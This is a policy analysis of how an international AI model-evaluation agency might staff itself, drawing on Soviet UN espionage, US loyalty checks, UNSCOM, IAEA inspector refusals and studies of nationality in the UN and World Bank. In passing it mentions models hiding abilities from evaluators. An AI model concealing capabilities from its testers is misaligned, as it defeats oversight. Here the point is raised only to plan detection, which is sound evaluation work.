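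The account of how Moscow controlled its staff is more useful to an AI agency than the estimate of how many were spies. The Foreign Ministry nominated Soviet staff, who did not apply to the UN themselves, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them. They came on short contracts and then returned to a ministry. The Soviet mission supervised their UN work and helped write their appraisals. They handed their entire UN salary to a clerk at the mission, who paid them a Soviet diplomat's salary plus 10 per cent. The committee estimated these kickbacks at about $20 million a year.

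This made every Soviet employee, spy or not, dependent on the government, and all of them had to help the KGB if it asked. The model agency could look for the same signs of dependence without guessing at anyone's loyalty. It could accept applications only from individuals, pay salaries into accounts that employees control, and renew contracts without asking a government for permission. Independent renewal matters because a secondee who breaks with their government may also lose their job, as Yakimetz lost his at the UN when he sought asylum.

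According to the committee, the Soviet Union also exploited the geographical rule by deliberately staying underrepresented to improve its chances of getting the posts it wanted. Under a system of desirable ranges, a government that puts forward a few strong candidates, and only for sensitive posts, will stay below its lower limit, which gives recruiters a reason to favour each of them. An AI agency could reduce the incentive to do this by giving no geographical preference for the few posts with the widest access to secrets.

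Personnel offices were also a target. The Soviet head of personnel in Geneva gave allies temporary contracts in key positions, which let them apply for the permanent jobs as internal candidates. The KGB wanted access to staff files because they showed who had debts or a grievance. An agency that vetted its evaluators thoroughly would hold even more revealing files, and would need to guard them almost as carefully as the models.

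The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* describes how the United States extended its travel restrictions on Soviet-bloc diplomats to UN staff from the same countries. The foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted tighter limits. The restrictions applied to spies and ordinary officials alike. An AI agency based in the United States or China could face the same difficulty, because the host government could restrict some of its staff regardless of the agency's own rules.

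Checking for Soviet passports would not have caught everyone either. The committee mentions Arne Treholt, a member of Norway's delegation to the UN, whom Norwegian prosecutors accused of passing NATO secrets to the Soviet Union. He met his KGB contact in the UN library.

### American loyalty checks on Americans

The United States had earlier tried to control which of its citizens worked for the UN. In 1949 the State Department secretly agreed with the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, to comment on American employees and applicants it suspected of being communists. *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1953), a secret cable, describes what followed. In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York began looking for communists among the UN's American staff. It indicted nobody, but several employees refused to answer questions, saying they might incriminate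 themselves, and Lie dismissed a number of Americans.

President Truman formalized the checks in January 1953 with *Executive Order 10422*. The order required the FBI to investigate every American whom the UN employed or was considering for its internationally recruited staff. A loyalty board would then advise the Secretary-General whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty" of the person to the US government. The evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any group the Attorney General had listed as subversive.

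The Secretary-General formally kept the final decision, but he was under heavy pressure. Matthews thought that if the General Assembly blocked the arrangement, Congress would inevitably withhold money from the UN or make it illegal for Americans to work there without clearance. He expected most governments to agree only if they believed American support for the UN depended on it. Some delegates privately feared that staff would become so subject to their own governments that the UN could no longer recruit an independent secretariat.

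The checks went on for 33 years. William Hinton, a farmer who had written several books about China, advised a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia. He received clearance in 1980, 1981 and 1982, but the next request took about twenty months. Because of that delay he got no UN contract for 1983, although the government never found him disloyal.

Hinton sued, and in April 1986 a federal judge struck the order down. Troutman (1986), in *Hinton v. Devine*, found that the order did not define loyalty or the "derogatory information" that investigators were to look for. Officials could pass such information to an employer before the applicant had a chance to answer it. The order also treated sensitive and non-sensitive jobs alike. The First Circuit appeals court had already ruled against the checks in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), which concerned a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health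 Organization. The Hinton ruling went further by barring the government from advising any international organisation about the loyalty of any American citizen, according to *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, a note by Mark Roy of the UN's Panel of Counsel.

The founders of an AI agency should expect similar requests. Either power might insist on clearing its own nationals before they could see a model. It would have more leverage than Truman had, because it could also withhold the model. The agency would then lose people whose politics their government disliked, and other governments would assume that those who passed would reliably serve the state that cleared them.

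### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM started in much the same position as a new AI agency would. No international system for inspecting such weapons existed, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the body that later replaced UNSCOM, and the UN had few of the necessary experts.

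UNSCOM borrowed staff from defence laboratories and from national delegations to arms control talks. Their governments usually went on paying their salaries, while UNSCOM covered travel and daily expenses. Borrowing staff let UNSCOM send its first team to Iraq in June, only two months after the Security Council's resolution. It also saved money, which UNSCOM was short of. Iraq was supposed to pay for the inspections but did not agree to sell oil for that purpose until 1996, so UNSCOM relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets.

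In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians had used UNSCOM to spy. They had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office and hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the operation reportedly took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with its task. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman admitted that the United States had gathered intelligence but said it was all to support UNSCOM.

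A separate American operation did aim to help the inspectors. According to Time, monitoring gradually turned into espionage as Iraq hid its weapons and the inspectors grew eager for any way to find them. An AI agency that suspected a secret training run might be just as eager for an intelligence service's help, and might not ask what else the service was collecting.

These reports did not end the inspections by themselves, because Iraq had already stopped cooperating by the time they appeared. But they gave governments that wanted UNSCOM abolished, including Russia, a much better argument.

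UNSCOM made this kind of abuse easier because governments that lent it inspection equipment usually sent their own people to operate it, which gave inspectors from other countries less reason to look inside. The AI equivalent would be a testing computer or an AI tool that a government or company supplied together with an engineer to run it. The agency would need staff of another nationality who could take the system apart.

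### The rules for the next inspectorate

A UN review panel recommended in 1999 that UN employees should carry out inspections wherever possible. The United Nations (2000) adopted this approach in its plan for UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Most staff would be on the UN's payroll and bound by Article 100. Governments could supply experts for free only in special circumstances and with the approval of UNMOVIC's head. For rarer skills, UNMOVIC would keep a list of outside specialists, train them in advance, and put them on UN contracts when it needed them.

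Under the plan, governments could give intelligence only to UNMOVIC's head or to a single office, which would assess it and share sensitive material only with people the head had named. UNMOVIC would give no intelligence in return, though it could ask governments to clarify what they had sent. Only those who needed to know would learn the place and time of an inspection in advance.

These rules deprived UNMOVIC of some experience. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. The Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* reports that Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's first head, thought he would very likely hire some of them because he needed their institutional memory. The article also says that the ban on borrowed inspectors was partly meant to keep intelligence agents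 out of the teams. An agent can still apply for a UN contract, though the contract makes the agent easier to dismiss.

An AI agency could copy most of this plan if it could afford the salaries. UNSCOM borrowed staff partly because it was short of money, and an agency that could not compete with AI companies for staff would soon be tempted to borrow them too. The list of trained specialists may be the most useful part, since an engineer who would never accept a UN career might agree to work on a UN contract for a few weeks.

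### When a state refuses an inspector

Even if an agency trusts its own staff, the state it inspects may not let them in. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA tells a state the name, qualifications and nationality of each inspector it proposes. The state can refuse an inspector or withdraw its acceptance later, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the head of the IAEA can take the matter to its board. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 30 days to reject inspectors on the OPCW's list, but once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team.

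Iran used this right in September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran and had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. Iran accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of using the IAEA's board for political purposes. A diplomat told the news agency AFP that the inspectors were French and German. Grossi acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed Iran's decision but condemned it as disproportionate. The IAEA could still inspect, but it had lost inspectors who would be hard to replace.

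Refusals would do more damage in AI, where fewer countries have experts. Suppose the model agency has 60 evaluators: 21 Americans, 21 Chinese, 10 from allies of the United States and 8 from elsewhere. The table shows who would be left to examine a model at a Chinese company.

| Rule | Evaluators available | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 60 | 35% |
| China refuses Americans | 39 | 54% |
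| China also refuses citizens of American allies | 29 | 72% |
| The agency also keeps Chinese evaluators off Chinese cases | 8 | 0% |

Each refusal removes expertise and makes the remaining team more Chinese, so the United States would be less likely to believe its findings. If the agency then keeps Chinese staff off Chinese cases, it restores neutrality but has only eight people left, some of whom might lack the experience to examine a frontier model. The same thing would happen in reverse at an American company.

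The agency's treaty could limit the damage by letting a state refuse individuals but not nationalities. It could require the state to give a reason, such as an inspector's recent work for a competitor of the company being inspected, and limit the number of refusals a year. The agency could publish the nationalities of those refused, so that any pattern would be obvious. But a strict limit might keep one of the powers from joining, since neither would like to give up control over who enters its most important laboratories.

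### What an AI agency would hold

How much harm an untrustworthy employee could do depends on the material. The agency might hold at least four kinds of secret.

| Material | What a leak would allow | How it could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Running a copy of the model without its safeguards | As a very large file |
| Training methods | Building a comparable model sooner | In someone's memory |
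| Chip inventories | Judging a rival's capacity, or finding sites to sabotage | As a short list |
| Unpublished weaknesses | Attacking systems before anyone repairs them | As a short description |

Model weights are probably the most valuable item, but they are also among the easier ones to confine. Because the files are so large, the agency could make them hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves the building, and it could notice an attempt to copy them. It could also avoid holding the weights by running its tests on the company's computers.

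Training methods are harder to protect. An experienced engineer can remember a good idea after hearing it once, and may use it years later in another job without meaning to betray anyone. Server security can't prevent this, so the agency would have to limit who hears the idea. A chip inventory is also easy to take, but it goes out of date as companies buy and move equipment.

Companies already restrict such access. OpenAI at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The agency would want to be among such testers, but if the company could choose which of the agency's staff qualified, it could shape the evaluation team without formally refusing anyone.

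### Who could receive a finding about cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They do not mention telling any other government. They have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret.

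If the model agency had existed, the companies would have had to decide whether to tell it too, and the agency would have had to decide which of its staff could know. If only Americans could receive American findings, the agency would be little more than a branch of the US government for this purpose, but if all staff could receive them, the companies might report nothing. The laws of both powers add to the problem, because China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country.

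All staff could know that a weakness exists and that governments should replace the affected systems, since Anthropic has now made both facts public. Hardly anyone would need to know how the attack works, but the people who help governments plan the replacement would need to know which systems are affected. These planners should come from many countries, because every country uses the same internet.

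The agency could confirm the discovery without learning the method. A Chinese and an American cryptographer on its staff could together create a new secret key and give the companies only what an attacker would normally see. If the companies recovered the key, the weakness would be real. The test might have to use a shorter key than people use in practice, because the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. A successful test would also help other researchers decide where to look, since they would know that an attack on that particular system is possible.

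Timing would also cause distrust. The companies are not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries, so other governments cannot tell how long the United States knew about the weaknesses before they did. China might suspect that American intelligence agencies used the interval to read its messages. The companies could give the agency a sealed, dated record of each discovery when they make it, to be opened after the repairs. Everyone could then find out how long the interval was, although the record would not shorten it.

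### Remedies and their costs

The ratings below compare five remedies by how well they deal with each of the original worries. They are matters of judgement.

| Remedy | Leaks | Slanted findings | A rival's suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by need | Large help | Little help | May increase it |
| Mixed-nationality teams | May increase them | Large help | Large help |
| Methods that reveal only a verdict | Large help | Some help | Large help if both sides trust the equipment |
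| Vetting by the agency | Some help | Some help | Some help |
| Exclusion by nationality | Some help | Some help | Increases it in the excluded country |

Access by need means that staff see only what their current task requires. It helps mainly by reducing the number of people who know a secret. The next table gives the chance of at least one leak in a year if each person with access acts independently. The individual risks are invented. In the last column, a national of the rival power that most wants the secret is five times as likely to leak it as anyone else.

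| Who has access | Everyone has a 1% risk | Rival's nationals 5%, others 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 evaluators, 21 of them the rival's nationals | 45% | 77% |
| The 39 who are not the rival's nationals | 32% | 32% |
| Six people, two of them the rival's nationals | 6% | 13% |

Even on the less favourable assumption, a mixed group of six is much safer than a group of 39 that leaves out every national of the rival. Excluding the rival's two nationals from the six would lower the risk further, to about 4 per cent, but the agency would lose its best answer to that country's doubts. Mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in small groups. Managers could also use "need" as a pretext for excluding people by nationality, so the agency should record who receives access and review the pattern.

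Mixed teams are most useful for preventing slanted findings. The agency could require two people of different nationalities to run each important test and sign the result, with a written dissent if they disagree. A government that told one of them to slant the result would then achieve little unless the other missed the problem. But citizens of both powers would see the material, and the work would take more staff time. If every evaluation needed two people instead of one, the same staff could complete only half as many.

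Some inspection methods reveal only the result. Nuclear researchers have built devices that measure an object's radiation and show a green or red light, so an inspector can confirm the object is a warhead without learning its design. An AI agency could similarly run a sealed set of tests on a company's own computers and take away only the scores, or check that chips respond on time without seeing what they are computing. A Chinese inspector could then inspect an American site with much less risk.

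Both sides would have to trust the device, and the hidden antennas in Iraq show why they might not. To build that trust, the two powers could make several identical copies together, then pick one at random to use and another to take apart. The device also gives verdicts only on questions chosen in advance. An evaluator who notices strange behaviour has to follow it up, often by reading the model's outputs at length. These methods therefore suit inspections of data centres better than open-ended evaluations.

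Vetting assesses candidates individually. If the agency did the vetting instead of governments, it could ask every candidate for a sensitive post the same questions about money, other employers and obligations to a state. It could avoid the faults of the American programme by defining what it was looking for, setting a deadline, exempting ordinary posts, and letting candidates answer the evidence and appeal. Governments could submit information about a candidate through a single office like UNMOVIC's, but could not block an appointment.

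However, the agency would have no police or intelligence service, and some countries' records would be much easier to check than others'. A careful spy would probably pass the vetting. Honest candidates would give up some privacy, and those from countries with poor or closed records might wait longest and lose the job because of the delay, as Hinton did.

Excluding staff by nationality is the simplest remedy and the easiest to explain to a worried company. It can also reduce a real risk, because some governments can put pressure on citizens abroad through their relatives at home. But nationality may be a poor guide to whether a person can be trusted. The rule would bar a Chinese citizen who has lived in California for 15 years and let in someone like Treholt. At the UN it would probably also be unlawful, since the tribunal in the Estabial case did not even allow the UN to reserve a post for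 one group of countries. An agency founded by allied states could exclude a rival's citizens, but it would still have to decide whether to hire citizens of its member states who were born in the rival country.

Governments can object to a person without objecting to all their compatriots, as Ukraine did over a Russian member of the UN AI Panel. The agency could also judge employees individually, keeping one off a particular case because of a former employer, a financial interest or a promised job. If it excluded someone because of nationality, the exclusion should cover only that case, and the agency should put the reason in writing and review the exclusion after a fixed time. The employee should lose no pay or chance of promotion. Otherwise, Chinese and American evaluators might spend years on minor work because of their nationality, and the best of them would leave.

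## Evidence on competence, influence and legitimacy

Keeping Chinese evaluators off Chinese cases makes sense only if nationality affects people's decisions at work. The argument over quotas also depends on factual claims. Opponents expect a quota to produce weaker staff, while supporters expect better-informed work and more trust. Researchers have tested parts of these claims, mostly at the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. None of the tests involved an international AI evaluator, so the model agency's founders would have to judge which findings apply to it.

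### What happened as staffs became more international

*The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (Parizek and Stephen) examined 35 UN bodies from 1997 to 2015 and found that the nationalities of their staff had become more representative, with the shift mainly away from powerful states. *The long march through the institutions* (Parizek and Stephen, 2021) looked at Brazil, Russia, India and China over two decades and found that some posts had moved from established powers to emerging ones.

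Both studies count people and show that a staff can become geographically broader, but neither measures whether the organisations did better or worse work afterwards.

Across 34 international organisations and 174 member states, recruitment data show that countries with more people who have relevant work experience have a larger share of the staff, but countries with more well-educated people do not. These results take other explanations into account. They support the case for trainee posts over scholarships, since another degree may not help a candidate much. But general work experience is far easier to find than experience of testing frontier models, so the data are weak evidence of how many suitable evaluators a country could supply.

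### Does a wider staff do worse work?

The most direct evidence weakly links national diversity among staff to better performance. In a sample of 14 international bodies, including WHO, UNICEF and the World Food Programme, those whose professional staff came from fewer nationalities tended to get lower performance scores. The scores combine assessments by five governments (Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States) and by a joint assessment network.

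Fourteen organisations is a small sample, and all five governments are rich donors with their own view of good performance. Causation could also run the other way, with weak organisations attracting applicants from fewer countries. The result gives reason to doubt that national variety among staff does great harm, but it is not good evidence that variety helps.

An AI evaluation team would probably be far more concentrated by nationality than any of the 14 bodies, so a pattern found among their fairly mixed staffs may not hold for it. The measure of concentration is the sum of the squared share of each nationality, which equals 1 if everyone comes from one country. A team that was 35 per cent American and 35 per cent Chinese would score at least 0.245, while the model agency's whole staff would score only about 0.04 if it matched the UN formula.

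Studies of individual World Bank projects have much more data. *A Puzzle with Missing Pieces* finds that the people who design a project help to determine whether it succeeds. Experience of earlier World Bank projects is the main predictor of their contribution, while age, education and country location do not predict it.

Knowing the country matters too. *Policy recommendations of international bureaucracies* (Busch, Feil and colleagues, 2021) surveyed national administrations in more than 80 countries about financial policy advice from 15 international bodies. Bodies had more influence if they tailored their advice to the country and had close ties there. *International bureaucrats and organizational performance* (Mirko Heinzel, 2022) used data on the nationality, education and careers of World Bank staff who lead project teams. Knowledge of the country was associated with better projects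 on average, but knowledge of the sector, such as energy or health, was not. There was some evidence that staff with both kinds of knowledge did especially well.

The World Bank study is not a reason for an AI agency to care less about technical expertise. The World Bank appoints team leaders who already know something about development projects, so the study compares competent people with one another. If nearly everyone knows enough about energy, a bit more knowledge may make little difference. An AI agency could easily hire someone who does not know enough about frontier models, and the World Bank data contain few people who know too little for their jobs.

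Heinzel also found that relevant and varied experience mattered more than length of service, and suggested moving staff between countries less often. A drawback of fixed terms is that each departure removes someone who has learned how a particular government or company works.

### Why the cost is so hard to measure

To measure any loss in performance from a quota, researchers would need to compare how well the chosen candidate performed with how well the rejected one would have performed. They cannot observe the rejected candidate's performance, and they often lack data on the chosen candidate's because few organisations record it in a usable form. According to *A Puzzle with Missing Pieces*, the World Bank's routine data leave out important inputs to its projects, although the Bank could collect this information.

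A small agency would also struggle to detect even a serious difference in error rates between teams hired in different ways. Suppose that teams hired purely by test score reach a wrong conclusion in 10 per cent of evaluations, and teams hired with a geographical preference do so in 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the agency would need about 680 evaluations by each kind of team. If it completed 40 evaluations a year in total, this would take 34 years, and it would also have to find out which conclusions had been wrong.

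The agency could learn who is competent much faster by planting known faults in test models and seeing who finds them. One evaluator could work through dozens of these cases in a few months. The results would cover only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, but they would be better evidence on competence than any of the studies above.

Vacancies may reduce an organisation's output more than choosing candidates by geography does. At the end of 2024, nearly 18 per cent of the UN's geographical posts were vacant. If 30 per cent of the filled posts had gone to people chosen for geography, those people would have to be about 72 per cent less productive than the candidates they displaced to reduce output as much as the vacancies did. A gap that large is hard to believe if everyone appointed had met the standard for the job.

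If the second choice for a post does 10 per cent less useful work than the first choice would over a five-year term, the agency loses half a year of work. It loses the same amount by leaving the post empty for six months while it looks for somebody better.

This comparison has two problems. A quota can itself cause delay, for example when a manager reopens a search because no candidate came from an underrepresented country. Averages are also a poor guide to how well a team will evaluate AI models. If only one member would have noticed that a model was hiding an ability, replacing that person could spoil the whole evaluation, however productive the others were. A geographical preference is therefore likely to do little harm in most posts but could do a lot in a few.

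### Does nationality affect decisions?

*Divided loyalties?* (Heinzel, 2021) provides the best test of whether officials favour their own countries. When the World Bank lends money for a project, the borrowing government buys goods and services, and a World Bank team leader checks the larger purchases. Heinzel examined more than 50,000 contracts in 1,729 projects and compared the same team leaders' projects in their home countries and abroad.

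The table shows how the results at home differed, in percentage points. Each row adds controls to the row above.

| Controls | Chance that a national supplier won | Chance of restricted bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader and type of loan | +18.8 | −7.2 |
| Also size and documentation of contract and project | +19.0 | −7.5 |
| Also sector in each year | +21.5 | −8.2 |
| Also country in each year | +6.0 | −1.0 (no clear difference) |

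The last row is probably the most reliable because it accounts for the possibility that team leaders more often work in their home countries when companies there are strong enough to win anyway. On that estimate, national suppliers were still about six points more likely to win when the team leader was from the same country. Nationality therefore seems to affect outcomes, though much less than the first three rows suggest.

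It is harder to say whether this is favouritism. Restricted bidding, such as inviting only one company, is a common warning sign of corruption, but it was no more frequent, and perhaps less frequent, when team leaders worked in their home countries. Heinzel concludes that these leaders used their knowledge of the country to recognise good local suppliers, which the World Bank wants them to do. Staff who had supervised more projects in a country showed a similar but weaker pattern, as one would expect if knowledge were the reason, but this effect was no longer clear under the strictest controls.

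This interpretation is plausible, but the study does not establish it. It does not measure whether the winning suppliers did good work, and a team leader can also favour a compatriot in an open competition. In addition, Heinzel could identify the nationality of only about half of the World Bank's team leaders, using public sources such as CVs and personal websites.

For an AI agency, differences in approval rates between evaluators of different nationalities would cause trouble even if they came from knowledge rather than bias. Suppose Chinese evaluators approved Chinese models six percentage points more often than their colleagues did, because they understood the documentation better and raised fewer false alarms. This would look exactly like bias to an American official. Testing evaluators on models with planted faults could also help distinguish knowledge from bias. If the Chinese evaluators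 missed no more faults than their colleagues, knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

Traits other than nationality also affect what staff do. Alexander Kentikelenis, Valentin Lang and Lukas Wellner found that the ideological leanings of individual officials influence the policies of international organisations, according to Bocconi University. At an AI agency, two Americans might disagree more than an American and a Chinese engineer would about whether loss of control or everyday discrimination deserves attention. Critics of the UN AI Panel already suspect that its priorities reflect its best-known members' research interests, and geographical quotas would not correct such a bias.

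Ege (2021) drew on interviews with international staff and the people who deal with them, and found that officials use their expertise in negotiations primarily to advance their organisation's goals rather than their governments'. People may be reluctant to tell an interviewer about helping their own government, so the finding probably understates national loyalty somewhat. It is also an average, and staff can behave very differently when a government controls its nationals' careers, as the Soviet staff described earlier did.

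Letting governments choose staff can also lower the quality of appointees. *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy* (Arias, Carnegie and Clark, 2026) examines more than 1,600 senior appointments to the UN system from 1950 to 2022. Populist governments were more likely to send underqualified people, but only if they led powerful states. The paper argues that weaker states need skilled diplomats to get anything from the UN, whereas powerful states will be heard whoever they send.

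The study examines ambassadors, whom governments appoint directly, rather than ordinary staff, but its argument could also apply to staff whom governments lend to an AI agency. In that case, the two powers with the most experts would have the least need to lend good ones. An agency that selected staff from open applications would be less exposed to this problem than one that accepted whomever a government offered.

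### Who holds the senior posts

An organisation whose staff is geographically balanced can still have unbalanced leadership. *Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2014) examines the nationality of senior officials in the UN Secretariat. The most overrepresented countries were small, rich democracies such as the Nordic states. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted how many senior posts a country held, even after the study allowed for the UN's duty to hire for competence and integrity. Of these, investment in diplomacy seems the most reliable predictor.

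Novosad and Werker describe national control of the UN as "remarkably sticky". American influence had declined, but the Secretariat was still more pro-American than the world as a whole. The importance of diplomacy is discouraging for poor countries, because embassies and campaigns for posts cost money. It also means that governments can still gain influence through diplomacy when a formula covers the whole staff.

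The clearest cases are posts that pass between nationals of the same country. Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* reports that when the UN's British humanitarian chief stepped down in 2024, his Tanzanian deputy took over temporarily, and many experts hoped the UN would end Britain's hold on the job. The Secretary-General instead chose Tom Fletcher, the sixth Briton in a row. All four heads of the economic and social affairs department since 2007 have been Chinese men, so the practice is not confined to Western states.

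The permanent members of the Security Council received more than 20 per cent of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022, though they make up less than 3 per cent of member states. The Western regional group, with 15 per cent of the members, received about 48 per cent. These comparisons, like the desirable ranges, depend on the measure used. The United States alone pays 22 per cent of the regular budget, so the five permanent members' share of senior posts is not high relative to their contributions. The appointment of six successive Britons to one job is better evidence of one country's hold on a post, because no formula based on contributions or population would produce it.

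Technical bodies have similar imbalances. *Bureaucratic representation in the IMF and the World Bank* (Weaver, Heinzel and colleagues, 2022) found that both organisations had made considerable efforts to diversify over twenty years. But people from low- and middle-income countries remained less common in key leadership positions, as did women and people without an economics degree from a prominent American or British university. Weaver and her colleagues think the organisations' technical needs and a limited supply of candidates may well explain this. An AI agency would probably give the same explanation, and it might be true, but the agency would still have to persuade governments of it.

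Rank is only part of the problem, since staff of the same rank can have very different assignments. The IMF and the World Bank tend to send staff whose nationality, professional background and gender carry high status to deal with economically powerful countries. An AI agency could similarly have a balanced staffing table but assign its American evaluators to frontier models and its Kenyan evaluators to training courses.

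Leaders also affect who gets hired below them. In 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, a country's professional staff grew by about four percentage points more in a year if one of its nationals had been head or deputy head the year before. At that rate, a country with 100 staff would gain about 20 extra over five years. There was no such effect for support staff, whom the agencies mostly hire locally. One reason for the growth is that governments gave more money to agencies that their nationals led, and donors often have a say in who works on the programmes they pay for.

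The effect weakened for rich countries after 2010 and became clearer for developing ones. Countries with close diplomatic ties to the leader's country also tended to gain staff. Some of the pattern may arise because countries that already work closely with an agency are more likely to win its top job, but their staff numbers were not growing unusually fast before the appointment.

At the model agency, this rate would take the United States from 37 staff to about 45 in five years, just past its upper limit of 43. A range for each country would therefore eventually detect the change, but it would not limit any country's share of the top jobs. Suppose eight of the agency's 12 directors, who decide what it tests and publishes, were American or Chinese. The two countries could still hold 74 of the 300 posts, exactly their combined midpoint. The agency could easily report nationality by grade and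 department, which would show much more than a total.

Some political balancing in senior appointments is probably unavoidable. *Leadership Selection in United Nations Peacekeeping*, which covers more than 200 appointments in 24 missions, describes the UN as weighing the need to please powerful states, reward states that contribute and find people with the right skills. An AI agency would depend on a few states for money, computing power and access to models, so the first two needs would matter a lot there too.

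### Local knowledge, fairness and trust

Geographical balance may benefit an organisation in three ways. Staff who know a country may do better work there. A fair chance of employment for everyone may make the organisation's procedures more acceptable. Governments may trust findings more if their nationals helped to produce them. An organisation can have any one of these benefits without the others, though supporters of geographical balance often speak as if they came together. The evidence for them is very uneven.

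The evidence is strongest for the benefits of local knowledge, and comes from the World Bank projects and the survey on policy advice. Both concern knowledge of a country, which nationality does not guarantee. Where staff are based may matter too. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of the World Bank's Global Footprint* found that moving staff into client countries made the World Bank more responsive and increased trust between its staff and government officials. The effect on projects was harder to isolate, and different measures gave inconsistent results.

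The evidence on fairness is mostly about what people believe. *Unpacking the Bureaucratic Representation–Legitimacy Relationship in International Organizations* (Badache, 2022) draws on 46 interviews with UN staff, personnel experts and representatives of member states. The member-state representatives regarded geographical balance as democratic, fair and a source of technical quality.

Badache used interviews to study how diplomats talk about representation. The interviews are useful because an agency needs diplomats' acceptance. But diplomats also want jobs for their compatriots and have every reason to describe this as a matter of principle. Interviews of this kind also can't establish whether a government would accept an unwelcome finding because the staff was balanced.

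Researchers also disagree about whether geographical balance impresses the general public. According to Badache, Johan Christensen argues that international organisations try to gain credibility with citizens by giving all nationalities equal access to jobs, while Magali Gravier thinks balance could influence member states but is unlikely to influence citizens. Gravier's doubt seems reasonable, since most people do not know who works at the UN.

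Survey experiments get around this ignorance by telling people who is in charge. In *Race Representation and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Steinberg and McDowell (2024) ran seven experiments in South Africa and the United States and three in Kenya, designed to separate a leader's race from their home region. Black leaders made an organisation seem more legitimate to Black citizens and had no strong influence on white citizens' views. Chow and Han asked Americans about a UN refugee agency team that investigated American refugee policy. Respondents thought better of decisions made by racially diverse teams than of those made by all-white teams.

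Both studies show that people care who makes decisions, but race and nationality are different. A nationality quota could still fill every senior post with white staff, and a racially mixed staff could be entirely American. The experiments also measure people's immediate reactions to a short description, and those reactions may fade when people hear about the organisation's actual work.

Performance also affects legitimacy. Chow and Han argue that a panel's make-up matters less when people already like the results. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* reports an experiment in four countries on the Security Council, the UN climate convention and the IMF, and concludes that no single quality of procedure or performance explains why people accept an organisation. A geographically balanced agency that missed a dangerous model would probably lose most of the public's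 confidence.

Trust from governments is the benefit an AI agency needs most, and the evidence for it is the weakest. *Birds of a feather?* (2020), by Heinzel, Jonas Richter and colleagues, comes closest to testing it. They asked senior civil servants responsible for areas such as tax and banking regulation whether the IMF and the World Bank were biased towards particular countries. Thirty per cent thought the IMF was biased, and 35 per cent thought the World Bank was.

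The researchers then tested four possible explanations: too few votes for the official's country, too few staff from it, distance from the United States in foreign policy, and different ideas about economic policy. The clearest result was that officials were more likely to see the organisations as impartial if their own government thought about economics in a similar way. Since the same survey asked about both, some officials may have called advice impartial because they agreed with it. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a few more posts would win a government's trust.

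| Expected benefit | Best evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Performance of World Bank projects; use of policy advice | Measures knowledge, which nationality only roughly indicates | Moderate |
| Fairness of procedure | Interviews with diplomats and UN staff | Diplomats have an interest in more posts | Moderate for beliefs, weak for behaviour |
| Trust by governments | Survey of civil servants on IMF and World Bank bias | Shared ideas explain more than staffing | Weak |

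### How much applies to AI

The strongest argument for hiring widely is that local knowledge would be useful for testing models in Hausa or Bengali, inspecting data centres and helping a ministry act on a warning. It would matter much less for judging whether a model is hiding an ability or whether somebody has tampered with a chip, and those are the posts where expertise is scarcest.

Experience of the specific task probably carries over better. World Bank staff do better if they have worked on World Bank projects before. Research cited by Arias and colleagues found that peacekeeping planners who had commanded earlier missions reduced civilian casualties by deploying troops more strategically. The equivalent for an AI agency is experience of evaluating models, which at first favours American and Chinese candidates. Their advantage should shrink if the agency gives evaluators from other countries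 real cases to work on.

Findings about trust are the hardest to transfer to an AI agency. Many governments in the World Bank and IMF studies are borrowers that need the money and must deal with the staff whether or not they trust them. The United States and China could ignore an AI agency. They would also be judging each other's nationals while competing for military and economic power, which is very different from disagreeing over tax policy.

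The reports of spying that damaged the weapons inspections in Iraq are a closer parallel, and they suggest that trust is easier to lose than to gain. There is no equally clear case of a wide mix of nationalities persuading a hostile government to accept a finding. Mixed teams may therefore be useful mainly because they give governments one less excuse to reject the results.

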